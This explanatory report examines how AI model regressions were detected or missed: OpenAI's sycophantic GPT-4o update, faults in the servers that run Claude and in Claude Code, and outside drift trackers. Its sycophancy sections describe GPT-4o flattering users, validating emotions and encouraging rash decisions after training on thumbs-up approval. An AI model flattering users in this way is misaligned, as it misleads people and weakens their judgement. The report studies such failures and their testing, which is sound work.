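OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems. Outside researchers had already built such tests. Anthropic developed one in 2022. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that, in that work, Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Sharma and colleagues then studied whether five assistants echoed users' opinions, gave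 way on facts or copied users' mistakes. These tests might have missed much of what went wrong in April, because they dealt mainly with opinions and facts, while the new GPT-4o also validated emotions and praised plans. More recent tests, such as ELEPHANT, measure how much a model flatters the user's self-image.

The A/B test came closest to real use and gave the most misleading result. Engineers narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tried those on some users. One of them, known as HH, became the April update. According to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

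Flattery can raise both of those measures while making the model worse for the people who use it. *What Is AI Sycophancy?* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment on 2,405 people that Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science*. People who talked once with a sycophantic model about a conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. On one exploratory measure, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% without the flattery.

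For this fault, the A/B test was therefore worse than an insensitive test, which would give a faulty update about the same score as a sound one. A test of approval may give the faulty update a higher score. The A/B test also used the same kind of signal as the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that earn a thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-ups to judge the result, so it could expect a high score whether the model had become more useful or more flattering.

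The random assignment of users in an A/B test is still valuable. OpenAI could have kept it and measured something else, such as flattery, by having judges rate a sample of answers from both versions. It could also have run the test for longer, since users who enjoy a compliment at first may find compliments annoying after a few days. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

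It is also possible that most users never minded the flattery. The online complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and neither of OpenAI's statements gives approval figures for the days after launch. If approval stayed high while the model encouraged rash decisions, testing approval for longer would not have revealed the fault either.

### How much weight to give an expert's impression

OpenAI's staff knew before the launch that some expert testers had doubts, which the company called "subjective flags". The update had good scores, and they released it because users in the A/B test had liked it. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, considered it the biggest mistake in the affair.

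The two accounts differ on how vague the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. If their report is right, the testers had identified the fault, and OpenAI could have tested for it directly before deciding whether to release the update.

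One correct warning does not show that a developer should stop an update whenever a tester feels uneasy. A new version nearly always has a slightly different tone, and people who know the old version well may find any difference strange. If testers had expressed similar doubts about four of the previous five updates, and those updates had turned out fine, their doubts about the sixth would mean little. OpenAI has not said how often its testers raised such doubts, and the public is much more likely to hear about a warning that proved right than one that proved wrong.

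A developer can treat a tester's impression as a first test and follow it with a confirmatory one, rather than ignoring it or letting it block a release by itself. In April, OpenAI could have asked the testers which conversations had bothered them, written a few hundred similar prompts, and collected answers from both the old and the new version. Judges who did not know which version had produced which answer could then have rated the answers for flattery. This might have taken several days. GPT-4o had only five major updates in about a year, so even needless checks on all of them would have done OpenAI little harm compared with exposing hundreds of millions of people to a bad version. A company that produces a new version every few hours could not do this each time and would have to reserve it for the strongest warnings.

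The developer can also check how reliable its testers' impressions are. Each tester would write down a judgement before seeing any scores or hearing colleagues' opinions, and the developer would later compare these judgements with what happened to users. With five updates a year, the developer would need years to learn much from the overall record, but it might learn sooner which testers notice problems that the other checks miss.

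### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. OpenAI had said little about the April update because it expected the change to be minor, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

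The new tests appeared in August 2025 with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on that model, gives results for a fixed set of conversations that might elicit flattery. The latest GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, compared with 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length. OpenAI also used A/B tests to measure sycophancy, and no longer only how much people liked the answers. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

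OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5, which weakens these results as evidence. If a similar automatic grader produced the results, the model may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the grader detects. Human judges, or a grader not used in training, would give stronger evidence.

Some users disliked GPT-5 and called it cold. OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers, and Altman promised a warmer GPT-5, as Futurism's *To the Curb* reported. The company then made GPT-5 friendlier while trying to avoid sycophancy. Doing both may be difficult. According to the title of a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. OpenAI also faced commercial pressure to make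 the model warmer. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

OpenAI has at least sometimes kept its promise to announce small changes. In February 2026, for example, it used its release notes to announce an update that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone. There is less public evidence of testing by volunteers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 partners gave feedback on the model before its release, but selected partners may not use a model as ordinary users do.

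OpenAI has published less about sycophancy tests since GPT-5. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy, and the parts of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that deal with model safety and health give no score for it. OpenAI may still run such tests internally. Both cards do report on emotional reliance, a related problem in which a model encourages people to depend on it. OpenAI introduced a test for this in October 2025, when it updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. This test is not a substitute for a sycophancy test, because a model can flatter someone's business plan without making them dependent.

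The emotional reliance test also shows how OpenAI now handles a possible regression. The share of acceptable answers in simulated conversations fell from 99.5% with GPT-5.3 Instant to 96.3% with GPT-5.5 Instant, which means unacceptable answers became about seven times as common. OpenAI reported that the change was not statistically significant and that experiments with real users showed no increase in bad answers. It released the model and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test differed. Checking a worrying score against a second source was sensible, but the card omits the number of conversations in the test, so readers cannot tell whether it could have distinguished a real increase of that size from chance.

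OpenAI used another method on GPT-5.5 that would work well for detecting sycophancy. It took recent conversations between users and an older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. It then graded these answers automatically to estimate how often the new model would produce forbidden content or deceive users. A developer could grade the same answers for flattery before any user saw them. One limitation is that the older model wrote the earlier answers in each conversation. OpenAI also warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

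### Whether the flattery has returned

No published test shows a return to the extreme flattery of April 2025, but milder sycophancy has persisted. The *Science* paper that Lee describes also tested 11 models from several companies on real requests for advice. People endorsed what the person asking had done 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. In another test, which used about 2,000 stories from an online forum whose members had mostly judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

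Reports from late 2026 differ on whether chatbots have become less sycophantic. *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More* (Gubailovsky, 2026) describes a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users. According to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), the University of Cincinnati noted that companies have made substantial changes since its researchers found that a few rounds of pushback could make chatbots repeat obvious falsehoods. Some users think that ChatGPT flatters as much as ever, though a reporter's five informal tests in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* suggested otherwise. These sources cover different models and use different questions, so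 they cannot show whether ChatGPT has become more or less sycophantic since GPT-5.

Small details of a test can also change its result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined SycEval, which measures whether a model abandons its answer when a user objects. How often models did so depended partly on whether the objection named a specific alternative answer and on where the prompt placed a formatting instruction. Such details could determine which of two models looked more sycophantic. A developer comparing versions over time should therefore keep the wording of its test fixed, and also check that any difference between versions holds under several other wordings.

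Sycophancy also varies with the subject of the conversation. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that an automatic grader had found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. If spirituality made up 2% of the conversations, the rate there could double to 76% and the overall rate would rise by less than one percentage point. A developer would therefore need enough test conversations on each sensitive subject to measure its sycophancy rate separately.

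## Two declines in Claude's quality that internal tests missed

The flattery in GPT-4o came from new training, but a model can also get worse when nobody has changed its weights. This happened to Anthropic's Claude in August 2025 and again in March 2026. Both times, users complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes and published a report. *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the 2025 decline to the servers and software that run Claude. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the 2026 decline to changes in Claude Code, a programming tool in which Claude reads and edits a user's files.

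| Fault | Introduced | Repaired | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler fault in choosing words | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Answers that went wrong unpredictably |
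| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | A less intelligent Claude Code |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Lower coding quality |

Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Claude models of increasing size.

### Three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each kind of chip needs its own adjustments, so a fault can affect one group of servers while the others work normally.

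In the summer of 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers that would let Sonnet 4 take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. On 5 August it began sending some shorter requests to these servers by mistake. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share was much lower for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

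A small share of requests can affect many users because each user sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests went wrong at random, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of getting at least one bad answer ($1 - 0.992^{45} \approx 0.30$). The actual errors were clustered because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the message before it. Some users therefore got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong.

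The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A feature meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice in which Anthropic said the decline in Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours. Sonnet 4 had the fault for about five days longer.

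The fault that was hardest to find appeared after Anthropic fixed a different one. Claude picks each token from a set of probabilities, and two steps in calculating them used different numerical precision on the TPU chips, so the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The compiler fault affected a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and when the servers processed certain numbers of requests together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools changed how the fault behaved.

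Anthropic had trouble telling when the problems were over. It announced on 9 September that it had resolved two faults, according to *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page. Three days later Anthropic added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. The log gives 4 September as the end of the routing fault, but the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own services until 16 September and was still under way at Amazon when Anthropic published its post-mortem.

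Choosing a fixed snapshot of Sonnet 4 would not have protected a customer from these faults, since all three were outside the model's weights.

### Three product changes in 2026

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long Claude thinks before it answers. Anthropic set the default to high when it released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026. Some users then waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks and was much faster, so the company made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in a message inside the program.

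The tests had therefore found this decline, and Anthropic had decided to accept it, a decision it later called "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic may have misjudged the decline because a slight loss on most tasks can accompany a larger loss on the hardest ones, where long reasoning helps most, but the post-mortem gives no results by task difficulty.

Anthropic added reminders that users could choose a higher setting, but most stayed with medium, which does not show that they were content with it. One programmer reported on the forum Hacker News that they learned of the change only when the output got much worse, after losing perhaps a day's work. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team answered complaints on the forum as bcherny. According to Fortune (2026), people on the Pro plan could not change the default in the desktop version of Claude or in Cowork, a related product.

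The deletion of earlier reasoning was meant to save users time and money. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can later see why it made an edit. It also keeps a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, so that the servers don't have to reprocess the whole text with every message. The cache expires if the user is away long enough. Anthropic decided that when a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code would delete the old reasoning once, leaving less text to process.

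A programming error caused the deletion to repeat at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Each deletion also made the cached copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Complaints about forgetfulness and usage limits therefore probably had the same cause, although they looked unrelated.

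Anthropic introduced the length limit with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. A line in the system prompt told Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests showed no regression. After the release, while investigating complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit.

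The 3% drop is not strong evidence on its own. Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks in an evaluation of 500. If someone tests the same model twice and its successes vary independently, the two scores will differ by three percentage points or more about a quarter of the time. Anthropic ran several evaluations on several versions of the prompt, which made it more likely that at least one would show a drop by chance. The drop in both models makes a real effect more likely, but the post-mortem doesn't give the number of tasks or comparisons. Anthropic was still right to act without conclusive evidence, because removing one line had little downside.

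### Why the averages hardly moved

An overall score can stay almost the same while some users get much worse answers. If a fault affects a fraction of requests, then

$$\text{fall in the average} = \text{share of requests affected} \times \text{loss on those requests}$$

If 1% of answers score 20 points lower, the average falls by only 0.2 points. Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were. If they also scored 20 points lower, the average for Sonnet 4 would have fallen by 0.16 points in early August and by 3.2 points in the worst hour.

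Chance variation makes such falls hard to see. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly can easily get scores up to 3.5 points apart on two tests of 1,000 questions each. Even a test run during the worst hour might have given a normal-looking score. A developer would need about 630,000 independent questions for each version to detect a fall of 0.2 points four times out of five, while raising a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons where accuracy had not changed.

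Testing the faulty servers separately would have been far easier. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% with the same reliability takes only about 80 questions on the suspect servers and 80 on sound ones. Most of the difficulty comes from mixing answers from faulty and sound servers, which a developer can avoid by recording which server, chip and software version produced each answer and comparing the groups.

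Many tests also score only the final result. Anthropic found that its evaluations missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, Claude might write a line of code with a stray character, see the program fail, and correct the line. A test that checks only the finished program would record a success, but the user would have waited longer and used more tokens.

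Separate faults were also hard to tell apart when their effects combined. In 2025 the three faults affected different models at different rates, so Anthropic saw what looked like random, inconsistent decline. In 2026 the lower default and the deletion of reasoning overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. Anyone who judged the first repair by the number of complaints on 8 April could have concluded that it had failed, because the deletion continued for two more days. The length limit arrived six days after the deletion ended, soon enough to convince some users that nothing had improved.

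### Faults that the tests could not trigger

The deletion of reasoning occurred only after a user had left a session for over an hour. Automatic tests normally run without a break, and repeating them will not reveal the fault if none includes such a pause. Dilution therefore does not explain why Anthropic missed it. The remedy is to add tests for conditions such as old sessions, very long conversations and interrupted tasks.

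The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An internal experiment and an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning made the fault hard to reproduce. The display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic therefore missed the fault even when testing versions built for the public, and took more than a week to confirm the cause.

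Both cases show why a developer should test the system that its users receive, with the same software, settings and servers. In 2025, a test on correctly configured servers would not have found the routing fault. In 2026, the faults were in Claude Code and two related products but not in the API, so a test that called the model directly through the API would have missed them. A production test of Claude Code has to start the public version of the program, give it a task, and route its requests the same way as a customer's.

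Even then, most test requests will reach servers without the fault. At a fault rate of 0.8%, a developer that sent 10,000 test requests a day would hit the faulty servers about 80 times. That is enough to detect a 20-point loss within a day if the developer knows which 80 requests they were. The overall score would fall by only about 0.16 points, which is almost certainly too little to detect with 10,000 requests.

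### Complaints as a means of detection

Users noticed the declines that Anthropic's tests had missed. They use the model for tasks and in conditions that no test designer has thought of, and they can describe symptoms such as foreign characters in an English answer. Anthropic said that people who reported specific, reproducible examples enabled it to find and fix the 2026 faults.

But the reports took weeks to lead to a repair. Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month. In 2026 it started looking into reports in early March and made its first repair on 7 April. People always complain about some answers, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish the new complaints from the usual ones. Willison thought the 2025 case notable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

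Dilution affects complaints too. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of normal answers and 5% of answers from a faulty group of servers. If that group handles 0.8% of requests, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.03%. The developer would see the fivefold increase only by counting complaints for each group of servers separately.

Comparing the dates of complaints with the dates of changes also helps. Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August 2025, the day Anthropic changed how it spread its traffic, but the company did not immediately connect the two because the change was routine. Its privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the faulty answers. A developer can keep such protections and still learn a lot from a complaint if the user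 can choose to attach the conversation and the program adds its version and settings.

Some users collect stronger evidence than complaints. In 2026 Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 actions. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), she found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing it immediately, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Other outsiders, including the operators of a public daily tracker, ran their own tests of Claude Code.

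In his reply, Cherny thanked her for the care she had taken, but attributed the findings mainly to deliberate changes. Anthropic had stopped displaying Claude's reasoning by default, so saved sessions no longer contained it, and an analysis of them might have counted hidden reasoning as missing. This was a fair objection to some of her measurements, but it did not explain why Claude read less before editing, since reading a file is an action and not part of the hidden text. The analysis also reported that reasoning had become 67% shallower by late February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's post-mortem. Cherny pointed out that Opus 4.6 had been setting its own thinking time since 9 February, which may account for part of that figure. The post-mortem therefore supports the general complaint but does not confirm every number in the analysis.

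One user answered that Claude rushed to finish even at high effort, a valuable report because it ruled out the lower default as the only cause. Cherny asked for a formal bug report to find out whether this was a fault or "within variance". A developer could check many such complaints at once by rerunning the conversations, with the users' permission, on the current version and on one from before the complaints began, then asking judges to compare the answers blind.

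Users' estimates of the size of a decline deserve more caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the head of the security company TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. This is compatible with Anthropic's 3% figure, which covers only the length limit and a single evaluation, whereas TrustedSec tracked defects, security problems and unfinished tasks in its own work. But people who already suspect a decline may look harder for defects, and Nolan does not explain how the team allowed for differences between tasks.

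Complaints can also fall when quality has not improved. Some customers told Nolan's publication that they had cancelled their subscriptions, and people who leave no longer report faults. Others felt that Anthropic had at first blamed them for the problem, which might discourage them from reporting the next one. Automated work also produces few complaints. One user quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious in conversation but can go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later.

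### The remedies and what happened next

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release, and planned tools to help engineers investigate complaints without weakening users' privacy.

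The events of 2026 offer limited evidence that this helped. Anthropic reported that it immediately confirmed that the API and the serving software were working properly, whereas in 2025 it took weeks to discover that they were not. Better production tests may explain the difference, although confirming that a system works is a different task from finding a fault. The new faults were in the software between the user and the API, and Anthropic again depended on complaints to find them.

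Its remedies in April 2026 were aimed mainly at that software:

| Remedy | What it should catch | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| More staff use the exact public version of Claude Code | Faults absent from internal versions | Faults in situations that staff rarely meet |
| A broad set of evaluations, for each model, at every change to the system prompt | Declines like the one from the length limit | Declines smaller than the chance variation in the scores |
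| Removal of prompt lines one at a time | Harm from a particular line | Harm that two lines each cause, since one remains when the other is gone |
| Trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence | Faults that appear only in real use | Faults that are rare or that nobody measures during the rollout |
| Better automatic code review | Programming errors like the repeated deletion | Errors that depend on code the reviewer cannot see |

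The automatic review looks promising for catching programming errors. When Anthropic gave its reviewer the faulty code change again, along with the related code it needed, Opus 4.7 found the deletion fault and Opus 4.6 did not. But this test covered only one error, which Anthropic already knew about, and it did not measure how often the reviewer would flag harmless code.

Gradual rollouts also need a suitable measurement. In 2025 Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first, but this did not stop any of the serving faults. A small group limits how many people a fault can harm, but it also produces fewer complaints. If 1% of users receive a new version and the fault affects 1% of their requests, only one request in 10,000 across the whole service goes wrong. To detect the fault, the developer has to compare that group with the remaining users on a measure that the fault would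 change, and wait long enough for conditions such as an idle session to occur.

There was some dispute about whether Anthropic had fully reversed the length limit. InfoQ reports that a user still found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after the announced repair, and that a program the user wrote to counteract them improved the results. The instructions the user quoted, such as being "short and concise", are not the numerical limits Anthropic had described, so Anthropic may have removed those limits and left other requests for brevity in place. The improvement did not come from a controlled test, so it is weak evidence that the remaining instructions did harm.

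Faults that stop the model from answering have been much easier to deal with. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Opus 5* (2026) reports that the company announced an investigation at 09:17 on 26 July and a full recovery at 10:44. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records a fix on 27 November, six minutes after the first public notice. The faults may have begun before those notices, but software can count failed requests and alert an engineer when the number rises. A poor answer counts as a successful request unless a person or another program judges its quality.

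Anthropic appears not to have published another post-mortem about the quality of Claude's answers since April 2026. The remedies may be working, but both post-mortems followed weeks of public complaints, so a decline too slight for users to notice would probably not have led to another.

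## Outsiders' tests of whether a model got worse

Customers who suspect that a model has got worse can test it themselves. But they can rarely afford to run as many tests as the developer, and they often don't know what changed or when, so a lower score may be due to chance or their choice of questions rather than a change in the model.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, and OpenAI denied it. That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether a number, such as 17,077, is prime. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step.

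| Test | Questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers: correct answers | 500 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Sensitive questions: direct answers | 100 | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Programming: code that ran exactly as delivered | 50 | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

Both models improved slightly on a fourth test, of visual puzzles. Some news reports declared that ChatGPT was getting stupider, but Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

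Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They gave the same models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. The apparent collapse in mathematical ability was largely a change in which answer the model favoured. A model that always gives the same answer scores either 100% or 0% on a test containing only primes, but 50% on an equal mixture of primes and composites, the same as guessing.

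Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised their paper to include composites as well as primes, and GPT-4's accuracy on the mixture fell from 84% to 51%. This decline was much smaller than the first figures suggested, but the choice of numbers did not explain all of it. The June version had also stopped reasoning step by step, and the average reply shrank from 821 characters to fewer than four. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed this but doubted that it mattered, because the March version had mostly just listed the possible divisors and then announced a conclusion without dividing by any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's composites had no factor below 30, which ruled out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit, so their mixed test and the one in the revised paper may not be equally hard.

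A test of a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether to refuse a request, needs cases of both kinds, with a separate score for each. The 100 sensitive questions were all ones that a model should not answer directly. When the share that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, it may have become better at recognising harmful requests, or it may have been refusing more requests of every sort. A matching set of harmless questions on similar subjects would have shown which.

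The programming result had a different weakness. The June models put quotation marks and a label around their code, as a chat program does to display it neatly. Chen and colleagues counted the result as a failure because it would no longer run unedited, and did not check whether the code inside was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguished a model's capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). They saw no evidence that capability had fallen.

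Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the distinction between a change in behaviour and a loss of capability offers customers limited comfort. A business that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program would have found it broken in June. But the distinction affects the remedy, because that business could simply have stripped out the quotation marks around the code, whereas it could not have repaired a model that had lost the ability to program. A good confirmatory test would have been to remove the marks and run the code again. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor raised the general question of whether a test measures something intrinsic to the model or an artefact of the prompt.

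### MarginLab's tracker of Claude Code

Anyone could repeat the 2023 tests while OpenAI kept both snapshots available. Claude Code customers can't go back to last month's service, which depends on Anthropic's servers as well as on the model and the program. Showing that the service declined therefore requires measurements taken before the decline.

MarginLab, a company with no ties to the leading developers, has tested Claude Code every day since January 2026 on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmark's problems come from real software projects and could take a professional hours or days, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. MarginLab built its tracker in response to Anthropic's report on the faults of 2025, as *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* explains. It chose tasks that were unlikely to be in models' training data.

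MarginLab runs the tasks in Claude Code, the same program that customers use. It says it always uses the latest release and the best available model, according to a 
description quoted in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. The tracker can therefore detect faults in the program, which Willison (2026) noted had caused the complaints in spring 2026. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety instead ran every model in one uniform setup. That makes comparisons between models fairer, but it would not reveal a fault in Claude Code.

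In late January 2026 the tracker's baseline was 58%, meaning that Claude Code normally solved 58% of the tasks. Its latest one-day score was 50%, but MarginLab did not count that as a significant decline. MarginLab did count the smaller drop in the 30-day average, to 54%, as significant, because that average covered 655 runs and the one-day score covered far fewer.

### How far a score can move by chance

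Claude Code does not solve the same tasks every time, so its score varies even when nothing has changed. Statisticians call a difference significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large in under 5% of cases. If each run is like the toss of a biased coin, with a probability $p$ of success, then the score from $n$ runs will fall within this margin of $p$ about 95% of the time:

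$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an Anthropic researcher's guide to the statistics of model testing, recommends publishing the square-root part, called the standard error, next to every score. For 50 runs at 58%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points and the margin is 13.7. A one-day score has to be 44% or lower to count as a significant decline, so 50% was unremarkable. For 655 runs, the margin is 3.8 points, so a fall of 4 points only just exceeds it.

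Seven times as many runs should make the margin $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, times smaller. The thresholds that MarginLab later gave for Opus 4.6 are close to the formula for a single day but narrower for longer periods:

| Runs | Period | Margin from the formula | MarginLab's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One day | 13.7 points | 13.8 points |
| 350 | One week | 5.2 points | 4.8 points |
| 1,400 | Four weeks | 2.6 points | 2.3 points |

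A different baseline for Opus 4.6 cannot explain this, because it would change all three margins in the same proportion. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, MarginLab treats runs as coin tosses, but that can't be its whole method for the longer periods. It may be accounting for its repeated use of the same tasks, which can reduce the variation. The difference is small, but it would change the verdict on a monthly fall of 2.4 points.

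A more serious problem is that the calculation above treats 58% as Claude Code's exact normal score, when it is also an estimate from a limited number of runs. The tracker's graph began on 8 January, so MarginLab had little earlier data. If the baseline came from 350 runs, for example, the margin of error for the difference between it and the 30-day average would be 6.4 points, and the fall of 4 points would no longer be significant. A baseline from an unusually good week would also make an ordinary month look like a decline.

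### Whether a three-day fault explains the drop

When the tracker's figures attracted attention, a member of the Claude Code team announced that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the program on 26 January and reversed it on 28 January. This seemed to confirm the decline, but a fault that brief would have had to be severe to account for all of it.

A fall of 4 points over 655 runs means about 26 fewer successes than expected. If the fault affected three daily tests (150 runs) and Claude Code performed normally on the other days, its score on the affected days would have to average about 40%. With only two affected tests, the average would have to be about 32%. If the one-day score of 50% came from one of the affected days, a two-day fault is very unlikely, because the score on the other day would have had to be about 14%. A three-day fault remains possible, since chance can move a single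 day's score by 10 points.

Some or all of the fall could instead have come from chance, an error in the baseline, or another change in Claude Code. Anthropic might also have been testing a new version on a group of users that included MarginLab's account. The tracker's data cannot separate these explanations, although a chart of scores by date would show whether the decline began before 26 January.

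### False alarms from testing every day

A daily test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on one day in 20, or about 18 times a year ($365 \times 0.05$). About half of these are apparent declines and half are apparent improvements. Someone who checks the tracker every day for a month has about a 53% chance of seeing at least one false decline ($1 - 0.975^{30}$). If people discuss the score only when it drops, most of the drops they discuss will be due to chance.

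Longer averages help, but consecutive daily results are not independent. Today's 30-day average shares 29 of its days with yesterday's, so a few unlucky days can keep the average low for weeks. Ten significant results in a row may all be due to the same few days.

MarginLab also records how many tokens Claude Code reads, how many it writes, what they cost, how long each task takes, and how often the model uses a tool such as a file search. These measures could reveal a model that still solves its tasks but does so less efficiently. Each added measure also raises the chance of a false alarm. If MarginLab tested all five along with the success rate at the 5% level, and they varied independently, at least one would give a false alarm on 26% of days. But the measures vary together, since more tokens cost more money, so the true figure is lower.

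One way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence of a decline. To report only about one false decline a year, MarginLab would have to ignore any one-day score above 38%. But this stricter threshold would also miss more real declines. If an update lowered the success rate from 58% to 48%, a daily test would flag the drop about a third of the time with the ordinary threshold and about a tenth of the time with the strict one.

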